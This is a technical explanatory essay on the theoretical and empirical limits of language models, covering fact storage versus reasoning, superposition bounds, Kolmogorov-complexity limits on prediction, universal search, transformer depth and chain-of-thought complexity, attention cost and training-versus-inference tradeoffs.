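Li proposes that a model's parameters serve three purposes: storing facts, performing procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and handling language. Better training can fit procedures and language into fewer parameters, but each fact still takes the same number of bits to store. If this is right, scores on reasoning tests should rise over time among models of a fixed size, while scores on factual tests stay flat. Li checked this against developers' published scores on four standard benchmarks.

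| Test | Models | R² with log size | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 points |

The results match the prediction. Over a year of releases, scores for models of a fixed size rise by about 24 points on GPQA, which requires the most reasoning, and barely change on the two factual tests. MMLU requires both knowledge and reasoning, and its gain falls in between.

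Contamination could produce much of the same pattern. Developers know the popular benchmarks and can train on similar questions, whereas Li's questions were new in 2026. SimpleQA is some evidence against this, because it is also public and its scores hardly rose at fixed model size, but that comparison includes only ten models. A better test would run old and new models of the same size on reasoning problems that no developer could have seen.

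Li says the flat trend falsifies the Densing Law, but the two results do not conflict because they measure different abilities and different sets of models. Xiao and colleagues fitted their trend to the densest model at each date, while Li fitted all 100 models together. Most plausibly, models of a given size have become much better at reasoning since 2023 without storing many more facts.

Longer reasoning doesn't close the gap. Across 30 pairs of models with and without a chain of thought, reasoning raised accuracy on Li's questions by an average of 2.3 points, with the largest gain on the middle tiers and none on the hardest. Extra computation seems to help a model recall facts it has stored, but it can't supply facts, such as a founding year, that are missing from the parameters.

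### Keeping facts outside the model

With retrieval, a model searches a database, so it does not need to store every fact. Li cites earlier work in which retrieval succeeded on unpopular facts that models could not recall. Xiao and colleagues left retrieval out of their comparison, and Li excluded scores that models achieved with search, so both measured models working alone. The limit on facts therefore applies only to what the parameters hold.

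Retrieval moves stored information from the parameters to a disk, where space is cheap, but it adds computation. At two FLOPs per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 trillion FLOPs to read a thousand tokens of retrieved text, the same as for generating a thousand tokens. The model also needs enough knowledge to recognize when to search, choose the search terms and judge the results. Tools can replace some skills in a similar way. A program can do long multiplication exactly, but the model still has to set up the calculation and interpret the answer. A small model with good tools could therefore use far more facts than it can store, but the ability to use those tools would still have to fit into its parameters.

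### How networks pack features into vectors

Skills also have a minimum size, at least for certain kinds of computation. The proof of this concerns features, which are properties of the input that a network detects, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". Interpretability researchers study features because networks seem to represent information in these units. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) reports that researchers had identified about twelve million features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was likely orders of magnitude larger.

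A layer has far fewer neurons than this, so features have to share them. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and the layer's vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present in the input.

The review's smallest example stores two features in one number. The first feature adds 1 to it and the second subtracts 1, so a positive number means the first is present and a negative number means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero, the same value as when neither is present. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, this happens in one input out of 10,000. Reading the positive and negative parts separately requires a nonlinear step. A linear readout recovers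 only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

The number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with n neurons can therefore represent a number of features that grows exponentially with n, as long as only a few are active at once. Representation alone would place almost no limit on the number of features in a layer with thousands of neurons.

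### The minimum size of a computation

A network also has to compute new features from old ones, and this costs much more. Adler and Shavit study a network with on/off inputs that has to produce m output features, each of which is on when a particular pair of inputs is on. One fixed architecture must be able to compute any assignment of pairs to outputs, with only its parameters changing. The same m pairs can appear in m! different orders, and each order is a different function. The parameters must distinguish all of them, so for almost all of these functions they need about

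log₂(m!) ≈ m × log₂(m) − 1.44m bits.

For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits. The argument relies on counting a network's possible settings, which also gives the limit on how much random data the network can memorize.

The limit remains even if the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the test inputs, with ε below one half. Adler and Shavit pick a large group of functions, any two of which differ on more than 2ε of the inputs. One setting of the parameters cannot approximate two of these functions, because each would differ from the network on at most ε of the inputs, so they would differ from each other on at most 2ε. The network still needs a different setting for every function in the group, and the number of bits remains on the order of m log m.

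If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, a network that computes m features needs on the order of m log m parameters. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has about n² parameters, so with a fixed number of layers the network needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. Representing the same features takes only on the order of log m neurons. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, computing takes about 4,500 neurons and representing takes about 20.

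Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit, using on the order of m log² m parameters and √m × log m neurons. It assigns each output a random subset of neurons and sends both of that output's inputs to them. Each neuron in the subset adds the inputs, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero, so it gives 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The subsets of different outputs overlap slightly, which adds noise. Further layers remove the noise by averaging over each subset and rounding the results.

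If an 8-billion-parameter model held 28.8 billion bits and used all of them to specify pairs, it could compute at most about a billion arbitrary features of this kind. This figure is an estimate because it combines a proven bound with an extrapolated measurement of capacity. Nobody knows how many features a given skill requires.

### Why the bound may not apply to a particular skill

The bound applies to a family of functions, and a single function can need far fewer parameters. Shi and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the AND of every pair of its inputs in a fixed order. For d inputs there are about d²/2 outputs, but a construction by Hänni and colleagues needs only about √d neurons, apart from logarithmic and accuracy factors. Because the pairs and their order never change, the parameters don't have to specify them. A skill with a regular structure, such as adding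 numbers of any length, may likewise need few parameters, while a collection of millions of unrelated rules needs nearly as many as a list of facts.

Adler and Shavit's minimum of about m log m bits assumes that the order of the outputs is part of the problem. If it is not, and the network may make mistakes, the minimum falls to about m bits. Their construction needs inputs with few features active at once, and its size grows exponentially with the number of active features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks and found no more features than neurons. They think this is probably because the inputs were not sparse. Superposition may therefore save few parameters on computations that use most of their inputs at once.

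Training may also fail to find a compact solution. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network with 50 neurons had to compute 100 simple functions. When trained to minimize squared error, the network computed half of them well and did not compute the rest. When trained to minimize the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it spread the functions over shared neurons, using five to seven for each function. Both networks had 50 neurons, so size did not prevent the first from sharing them.

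Adler and Shavit conclude that distillation, pruning and quantization cannot shrink a network indefinitely while preserving what it can compute. Shi and colleagues add that applying the bound to a real distilled model would require showing that its task meets the bound's assumptions. A small model usually has to reproduce only the abilities its users need, and it may drop millions of the original's features. The bound would then apply to the features that remain, which researchers cannot yet count.

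## Why a general predictor cannot be a short program

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short program can find the pattern in whatever data it is given. The proof covers every computer program, including any architecture that might replace the transformer. A skill with a regular structure may need few parameters, but learning from arbitrary data is not such a skill. If it were, a model would need most of its parameters only to store facts.

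### Kolmogorov complexity and learning to predict

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a sequence of bits is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sequence 010101... has a very low complexity because one line of code can print it forever. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than a list of the results reproduces them. Changing the programming language changes K by at most the length of an interpreter for the other language, which is the same for every sequence. The inequalities below all hold up to a constant of this kind, c.

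Legg considers infinite sequences that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits and always returns a guess at the next bit. It learns to predict a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. This definition is generous because the predictor may use any amount of time and memory and make any finite number of mistakes, and nobody has to know when the mistakes have stopped.

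Any single sequence is then easy to predict. If a program of length K generates the sequence, a predictor of K + c bits can contain that program, run it and return the next bit. Sometimes a much shorter predictor is enough. A predictor that always returns 0 learns a sequence of a billion random bits followed by endless zeros, although the sequence has a complexity of about a billion bits. It gets about half of the random bits wrong, but those mistakes don't count because there are finitely many of them.

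### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

For every predictor p, there is a binary sequence on which all of p's guesses are wrong. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the earlier bits. Suppose p guesses whichever bit has occurred more often so far, and 0 if there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. Its next guess is 1, so the next bit is 0, which produces a tie again. The result is 101010..., a sequence that a slightly better predictor would learn at once.

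The program that writes this sequence consists of p and a few instructions that run p and flip its output. The sequence is therefore hardly more complex than the predictor:

K(sequence) ≤ K(p) + c.

The limit also applies to predictors that return probabilities instead of single guesses, as language models do. The program can write whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then gives each bit that occurs a probability of at most about one half, so its loss is at least about one bit for every bit written, no better than if it always gave 0 and 1 equal probability.

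Now suppose that p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n. It fails on its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But the complexity of the opposite sequence is at most K(p) + c, and therefore

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must be about a million bits long, however much time and data it has.

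### How close a predictor can come to the bound

Legg also describes a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n and is only slightly longer than n bits. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel, discards those whose output contradicts the sequence so far, and returns the next bit from one that remains. But some programs stop producing output, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever write another bit.

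The predictor solves this by storing a single number, h, which counts the programs of up to n bits that write forever. After seeing k bits of the sequence, it waits until h programs have each written k + 1 bits and ignores the rest. Once k is large enough, only programs that write forever reach k + 1 bits, and the wrong ones among them have all contradicted the sequence, so every prediction from then on is right.

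There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so h takes about n + 1 bits to write down, plus about 2 log₂ n bits to mark where the number ends. For n = 1,000, this is about 1,021 bits on top of a fixed amount of code. The shortest predictor for all sequences of complexity up to n is therefore between n and n + 2 log₂ n bits long, apart from constants.

### Which sequences need a long predictor

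This construction may take extremely long to run, but the lower bound also holds for fast predictors. Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so if p takes t steps to make a guess, generating the sequence that always contradicts p takes only slightly more than t steps per bit. Therefore no predictor can learn every sequence that programs of about its own length generate at about its own speed. Legg notes that the same reasoning applies to limits on memory and other resources.

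However, a predictor can be short if it has far more time than the programs that generate its data. Legg shows that one fixed predictor learns any sequence if some program can write its first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps for all large n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and keeps those whose output matches the sequence so far. It then predicts the next bit written by the first of these in a fixed order. After 100 bits, this would take more than 10^60 steps.

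With unlimited computation, the only sequences that need a long predictor are those that take longer than this to generate, which Legg calls practically impossible to compute. A process that a computer can simulate efficiently does not produce such sequences, so the theorem gives no reason to think that predicting its data takes a large program. A large program may still be necessary when computation time is limited, but how large depends on the data.

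For a real model, the bound is proven but very loose. The 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits is a program of about 128 billion bits, so it cannot learn every sequence with a complexity much above 128 billion bits. But its developers only need it to predict text written by people, which has many regularities, and nobody knows the complexity of the best feasible predictor of text.

The theorem is also consistent with a training program of a few thousand lines producing a model with billions of bits of information, because that information comes from the training data. If the training program counts as the predictor, the data it reads does not add to its length. Legg's bound concerns what a predictor must contain before it sees any of the sequence.

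### Searching for a solution instead of storing it

Given unlimited time, a short program can also solve a very wide class of problems. Leonid Levin published the method, universal search, in 1973. It works on any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as factoring a large number, where a single multiplication confirms a proposed answer.

Schaul and Schmidhuber's *Towards Practical Universal Search* sets out universal search in a few lines of code. In phase i, the search runs every program of length l ≤ i for 2^(i−l) steps, so each additional bit of length halves a program's time. It checks every output and stops at the first correct answer.

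Suppose that a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It gets enough time in phase l + log₂ t, rounded up. If no program is the beginning of another, phase i takes at most 2^i steps, and all earlier phases together take no longer than the last one. The search therefore finds the answer in about

2^l × t steps,

or at most four times as many, without any prior knowledge of the program. If l = 100, the factor 2^l is about 1.3 × 10^30. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text. Finding a 100-bit program that solves the problem in a single step could take as much computation as training the 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens 26 million times. Schaul and Schmidhuber consider the method impractical even for 50-bit programs, which slow it down by a factor of about 10^15.

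A system that already stores the 100-bit program avoids the factor of 2^100. Size and computation can therefore substitute for each other. On checkable problems, each stored bit reduces computation by at most about a factor of two, because universal search, itself a short program, already solves the problem in 2^l × t steps, where l is the solving program's length and t its running time.

Partial knowledge of which programs are likely to work also shortens the search. Schaul and Schmidhuber replaced the general programming language with one that gives those programs short codes. They tested this on logic problems that ask whether any setting of 250 variables makes a formula true. One available solver was fast but never stopped if no such setting existed, and the other was slower but handled both cases. Their code split the time equally among the slow solver, one run of the fast solver, and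 more runs of the fast solver from other random starting points. By construction, the combination takes at most three times as long as the better solver, but it can solve only this kind of problem.

A trained model can guide a search in the same way. If its parameters raise the probability of a correct answer from 2^−100 to 2^−20, a program that samples answers and checks them needs about a million attempts instead of 10^30.

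Whether a general method must be slower by such a large factor is an open question. Levin (2022) points out in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that every bit a programming language wastes doubles the search time. A language that expressed useful ideas very concisely could make the search much faster. Levin suspects that human brains contain something like it, since they evolved for jumping in trees and can still prove difficult theorems. He calls this just a feeling, and the ability to prove theorems is weak evidence for it, because mathematicians also build on centuries of other people's results. His formal question is whether, for every algorithm that solves a problem such as coloring graphs with three colors, another one is ten times faster on infinitely many inputs.

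Universal search fails when a computer cannot check answers quickly. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that covers many of these cases. While it runs the fastest program found so far, it searches through all mathematical proofs for one showing that a faster program also solves the problem. On large inputs it is only about five times slower than the fastest program with such a proof, if that program's running time is easy to predict. But it first has to find the proof, which takes twice as long for each additional bit of the proof's length. A proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, would take more than 10^300 steps to find.

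### The best program for a fixed machine

If programs can be any size, there may be no best one. Hutter cites Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones. This cannot happen on a fixed machine because only a finite number of programs fit into its memory.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define rational behavior for agents with limited computing resources. A perfectly rational agent would always choose the best action, but real agents need time to work out what it is. A chess program that calculates the perfect move will lose because its clock runs out. Russell and Subramanian therefore call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine has a higher expected score in the agent's environment. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or 2^26 bits,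 has 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because this number is finite, at least one of these programs plays chess under tournament rules as well as any program on that computer can, though Russell and Subramanian did not identify which one.

They did identify optimal programs in much smaller cases. In one example, an agent can use three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline falls at a random moment within 10 seconds. Running only the 7-second procedure scores 0.21 on average, because it finishes in time in 30% of cases, while running only the 5-second procedure scores 0.25. On a machine twice as fast, the same two procedures score 0.46 and 0.38, so the best program depends on the machine. With only three procedures, it is easy to compare every possible order.

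The same finite count appears in the debate about how far AI software can improve. A fixed stock of chips can run only finitely many different algorithms, so software improvements must eventually end. But the count would be finite whether the best possible model were slightly or vastly better than current ones, so estimates of how much improvement remains possible need other evidence.

Nobody can find the best program by trying all of them. Hutter designed a program that outperforms every agent of length l that takes t steps per action, but it needs about t × 2^l steps per action. For l = 2^26, no machine could run it.

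Legg shows that mathematical proof can also fail to identify powerful predictors. For every n, there are predictors that learn every sequence of complexity up to n, and any such predictor has a complexity of about n. Suppose a proof established that a particular predictor has this ability. A short program could then go through all proofs in order until it found one of this kind, and print the predictor. That program needs little more than the axioms and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, it would print something much more complex than itself, which no program can do, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that the limit is reached at about n = 1,000.

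Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger sets of programs. They propose a weaker standard, under which a program only has to do as well as any other program when it runs on a machine that is faster by some constant factor. They also expect learning to play a large part in finding good designs. Training a neural network is a search for a good design through learning. It finds one of the finitely many settings of the parameters, and no known theorem shows how close that setting is to the best one.

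## What a model can compute in one pass, and what extra steps add

A trained transformer performs a fixed number of operations for each token, about two per parameter, and most of them run in parallel. The number of layers limits how many can run in sequence. Developers choose that number before training, so a harder question does not get a deeper computation. A model may therefore store all the information an answer requires and still be unable to combine it in a single forward pass.

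### Parallel and serial work

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure serial work by circuit depth. They break a network into simple operations on one or two numbers and find the longest chain in which each operation depends on the result of the one before. Adding 1,024 numbers, for example, takes 1,023 additions but only 10 sequential steps, because a machine with enough processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

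In Google's Gemma 3 models, the longest chain of sequential operations in one pass has at most 4,490 steps in the version with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 in the one with 27 billion. The larger model performs about 54 billion operations per token, so on average more than four million run in parallel at each step. Longer input adds few steps, because attention over T tokens adds up T contributions in log₂ T steps. Going from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 adds 140 steps to the larger model. The chain lengths are upper bounds, since another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps.

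### What fits into a constant depth

The complexity class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve at every input length n, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and each can read any number of inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of layers is fixed and the precision grows only in proportion to log n. This remains true if the model runs a constant number of times.

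Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of ones, shows how much a constant depth can do. Let T_k be 1 if the string has at least k ones, and 0 otherwise. One layer of gates computes T_1 to T_n at the same time, and the alternating sum

T_1 − T_2 + T_3 − T_4 + …

is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. With five ones, it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. One more gate reads off the result, so the depth is the same for ten bits as for ten million.

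Training rarely finds such a solution. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the sensitivity of parity, which changes whenever a single bit is flipped. Earlier work showed that a transformer can represent such a function only at very sharp minima of the loss, which gradient descent seldom reaches on long inputs. A function's membership in TC⁰ therefore concerns what some setting of the parameters might compute, and trained models may fall well short of that. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) overstates the limits in the other direction by including multi-digit addition among the problems that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve. Addition is in TC⁰, and Amiri and colleagues cite a construction that does it without intermediate steps.

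Problems seem to need more depth when each step depends on the last and there is no shortcut such as counting. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of 60 rotations called A₅. The input is a list of n rotations, and the answer is the rotation that results from performing them in order. Order matters, so counting how often each rotation appears is not enough. Combining neighbors in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds, so the problem is in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with log n and whose gates each read only a few inputs. It is also as hard as any problem in NC¹. If NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, then no constant number of passes does better than guessing on long random lists.

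*Ceiling of a Task* also reports how many rotations small transformers could follow in one pass, after training that gave them the correct running result at every position. Models with 2 layers followed about 8 rotations, models with 4 layers about 30 and models with 8 layers about 110, regardless of the list's length. Each doubling of the number of layers extended the reach nearly fourfold. Four-layer models that wrote down the running result after every rotation solved all lists of up to 128 rotations. When filler replaced the written results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

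The same test on larger models is weaker evidence for the theory. He and colleagues described the rotations in words to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, none scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. But the models did just as badly on two other groups for which constant depth is enough, so the limits of TC⁰ cannot be the main reason they failed.

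### A limit that needs no conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit on repeated lookups that holds whether or not TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Suppose a prompt lists every employee's manager, every manager's office and every office's phone number, then asks for the phone number of the office where Anna's manager works. Answering takes three lookups, and each one after the first uses the previous result. In the formal task, the prompt contains L such tables in reverse order of use, followed by the starting value and the question, and most lookups also use a small extra key from the question.

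The theorem states that a decoder (a transformer whose tokens can read only earlier tokens, like nearly all language models) with L layers cannot solve the task with L tables whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d the dimension of each head, p the precision in bits and n the length of the prompt in tokens. It also requires that L be no larger than roughly log log n. With one additional layer, a very small model is enough.

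The proof treats attention as communication through a narrow channel. The tokens that hold the tables come before the question, so the network processes them without information about where the lookups start. Only the tokens at the end have that information, and in each layer each of them can collect at most about 2 × H × d × p bits from any one table. Chen and colleagues show that many different versions of the last table then produce the same messages but have different correct answers, so the model must get some of them wrong.

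Solving the inequality for n gives the shortest prompt at which the theorem applies:

n ≥ (H × d × p)^(16^L).

A model with 128 heads of dimension 128 at 16 bits has H × d × p = 262,144 (2^18). With one layer, the prompt would need at least 2^288 tokens, or about 5 × 10^86, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With two layers it would need about 10^1387 tokens, and with 32 layers a number with more than 10^39 digits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) does the same calculation for the 28-layer, 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and obtains 10^(10^34.4) tokens.

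At the prompt lengths people use, the condition sets no practical limit on any real model. For one layer and a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 2.4, and every useful transformer has a larger product of heads, dimension and precision. The theorem proves that depth matters for composition, because L layers need an enormous number of parameters to do what L + 1 layers can do with few.

### How written steps add depth

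Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. When the model writes a token and reads it back, information returns to the bottom of the network, so a chain of a thousand tokens gives a thousand passes in sequence. Each token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits, but later tokens can attend to all the earlier ones.

A transformer that writes intermediate tokens can simulate any ordinary computer program. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads one symbol at a time from a tape, looks up in a fixed table what to write and where to move, and repeats. A transformer can write one token for each of these steps, recording the machine's state, the symbol written and the move. In the next pass, attention computes the current position from the recorded moves and finds the last symbol written there, and the feed-forward layers apply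 the table.

Merrill and Sabharwal compared the length of a transformer's chain of thought with the running time of a Turing machine. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) builds on their result. A problem that a Turing machine solves in t steps takes a transformer about t tokens. A Turing machine can reproduce a chain of t tokens in about t² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, if t is at least the input length n. Transformers with chains of polynomial length can therefore solve exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time, including sorting, finding the shortest route on a map and combining rotations.

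Le and colleagues proved that for any reasonable length r and any ε > 0, chains of r^(1+ε) tokens can solve some problems that chains of r tokens cannot. For example, on inputs of length n, some problem is solvable with n² tokens but not with n^1.9. Comparing transformers directly with Turing machines gives a much coarser result, because the known way for a Turing machine to simulate a chain takes far more steps than the chain has tokens. Le and colleagues get the finer result by padding the input with blank symbols. If a slightly longer chain gave no advantage at one length, padding would show that it gave none at the next length up, and repeating this enough times would contradict the coarser result.

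A problem that takes exponential time still needs an exponentially long chain. With unlimited tokens, a transformer could run universal search, but it would be slowed by the same enormous factor as any other computer. In these results, the precision can also grow with the logarithm of the combined length of input and chain. A real model has a maximum context length and a fixed precision, and it has to learn the right steps.

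### How many steps a problem needs

A transformer whose chain of thought grows only with the logarithm of the input length can still solve only problems in TC⁰, so problems outside that class need longer chains. Researchers have proved higher minimum lengths for a few specific problems, but only for simplified models of a transformer.

Amiri and colleagues study a model in which each attention head reads only the token with the highest score. They prove that computing parity then takes a chain of thought at least proportional in length to the input. The proof fixes some input bits so that every head attends to them. Each number inside the network then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, and fixing those determines the next token of the chain. If the chain is much shorter than the input, repeating this for each token determines the final answer while most of the input is still free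 to vary. That is impossible for parity, because flipping any free bit reverses the answer.

Similar minimum chain lengths hold for finding the median of a list and for computing the middle digit of a product. A method based on the Fourier transform multiplies two N-digit numbers with a chain of about N log N tokens, which is close to the minimum. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network takes a chain at least proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. Filler tokens hardly help with parity, because a chain of identical tokens would have to be longer than any polynomial in the input length. All these bounds apply to the worst input of each length.

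In an experiment on parity with up to 500 bits, trained transformers succeeded if the chain recorded the running parity at about every third position or more often. Skipping positions this way shortens the chain by a constant factor, which the theorem allows.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model that limits communication. Wherever the text is split in two, only a summary of a few bits and a few individual tokens can pass from the first part to the second. In this model, the chain of tokens must grow in proportion to the input to decide whether a string has more ones than zeros, to decide whether any two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number, or to find a path in a graph. Following a series of k pointers takes only k tokens, even if the input is much longer.

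Parity needs no chain in the model with limited communication, because a single bit summarizes the first part of the string, but it does need one in the other model. A majority vote needs a long chain in the limited-communication model, although a single TC⁰ gate computes it. A minimum chain length proved in either model could therefore come from the model's simplifications and not apply to real transformers, which can average over thousands of tokens. The evidence is strongest for finding a path, which requires a long chain in both models and is outside TC⁰ under the usual conjectures.

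Tomlinson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on their three problems, with inputs of up to about 100 items. With reasoning off, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and its reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for inputs of 101 items on two of the problems, far more than the theory requires. These models could probably reason much more briefly, since GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at this length on two of the three problems with a visible chain of about 200 words. But if the theoretical minimums hold for real models, no constant token budget would be enough for inputs of every length.

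### The price of each step

Longer chains also make each token more expensive, because every new token attends to all the earlier ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model with vectors of length 4,096, a chain of m tokens costs about

16 billion × m × (1 + m/65,536) FLOPs.

For a chain of 65,536 tokens, attention takes as many FLOPs as all the multiplications by parameters, and the total is about 2 × 10^15 FLOPs. A chain ten times as long takes 55 times as many. If a problem needs a chain proportional to its input, the number of FLOPs therefore grows with the square of the input length.

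Duman Keles and colleagues proved in 2022 that any algorithm for computing attention over n tokens takes time that grows essentially with n², even if the result need only be approximate, provided that the strong exponential time hypothesis is true. This unproven hypothesis is about logical formulas in which each clause contains at most k variables. It holds that, for large k, no algorithm for deciding whether some setting of the variables makes the formula true is much better than trying all 2^v settings of v variables. The proof shows that attention can be used to search for a special pair among n vectors, a problem that already takes essentially quadratic time under the hypothesis.

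Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed in 2023 that, for n tokens with vectors of length about log n, an algorithm can approximate attention in nearly linear time if the largest entries of the vectors being compared grow more slowly than √(log n). If the entries grow as fast as √(log n) and the strong exponential time hypothesis holds, no algorithm can reach the accuracy their theorem requires in substantially less than quadratic time. Attention weights are computed from exponentials of products of these entries. When the products are small, a short polynomial approximates the exponential well, and its terms split into separate factors for each token, so the algorithm can sum over the tokens once and reuse the result. When the products are large, attention can pick out single pairs of tokens, and under the hypothesis finding those pairs takes close to a full search.

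These results still allow a faster chip or a better program to save a constant factor. They apply only to attention. A designer can let each token attend to only a few others or replace attention with another mechanism, but such a network computes a different function and may be unable to find a detail far back in the text.

### Exchanging training for inference

A developer can use computation to train a better model or to run a weaker one for longer. Andy Jones measured this tradeoff in 2021 on Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. His agents used a trained network to guide a search through possible moves, so he could vary training and search separately. At the same playing strength, agents with ten times as much training compute needed about one-fifteenth as much compute during play, until almost no search was left to remove.

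This rate implies a simple rule for dividing a budget. If C is the training compute and q the compute per move, equal strength means that q is proportional to C^(−1.18), because log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18. For M moves, the total C + M × q is smallest when

C = 1.18 × M × q.

A developer on this curve should use about as much compute for training as for all later use combined. But the exponent comes from small networks playing one board game, and in language models the amount of training compute that extra steps can replace depends on the task.

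Kurtulush's measurements show how much it varies. He tested instruction-tuned models on 800 questions from each of several benchmarks and on all 164 tasks of HumanEval, once with room for little more than the answer and once with up to 2,048 tokens for a chain of thought. The scores for two Qwen2.5 models were:

| Test | 7 billion, direct | 7 billion, with chain | 32 billion, direct | 32 billion, with chain |
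|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.1% | 91.1% | 39.9% | 93.8% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8% | 84.3% | 31.9% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.1% | 78.7% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4% | 45.7% | 62.2% | 85.4% |

On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the small model with a chain of thought scores 51 points higher than the large model answering directly. At the maximum lengths allowed, the small model's chain takes about 14 times as many operations as the large model's direct answer. If Alibaba trained both models on the same amount of text, the large one took about 4.6 times as much training compute. On MMLU, the large model answering directly outscores the small model with a chain. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning adds only about 2 points on obscure facts, which a model either has or hasn't stored.

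These results come from three models from 2024, including the Llama model that Kurtulush also tested, and one author sorted the benchmarks into depth classes by rough judgement. The high direct scores on MMLU may also come from questions the models saw in training. On programming, the chain made the smaller model much worse and the larger one much better, so a model needs some skill before extra steps help.

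Models trained to reason at length also depend on their chains of thought. He et al. took four open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, replaced their finished chains with filler, and forced them to answer immediately. On 500 competition mathematics problems, this lowered each model's accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. Over this twentyfold range, greater size let a model solve more problems directly but did not reduce the chain's contribution. The test may exaggerate the need for a chain, because these models learned to answer after reasoning, and a model trained to answer immediately might do better without one.

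## How much computation learning requires

A trained network may need only a few operations to answer a question, even when finding its parameters takes an enormous search. For some artificial problems, researchers have proved how large the search must be for a class of learning methods that includes the usual way of training neural networks. For learning from text, they have only formulas fitted to past training runs.

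### Finding four bits among fifty

The best-studied artificial problem is sparse parity. Each example is a random string of n bits, and its label is 1 if a fixed set of k of those bits contains an odd number of ones. The learner has to find out from labeled examples which k bits count. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, compare the problem to a light bulb wired to k of n switches, where flipping any of the k always changes the light.

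With n = 50 and k = 4, there are 230,300 possible sets. Each label carries one bit of information, so the learner needs at least 18 examples (2^18 is 262,144). A wrong set predicts a label correctly half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 18 examples, about one wrong set is left on average, and after 28, the chance that any are left is below one in a thousand.

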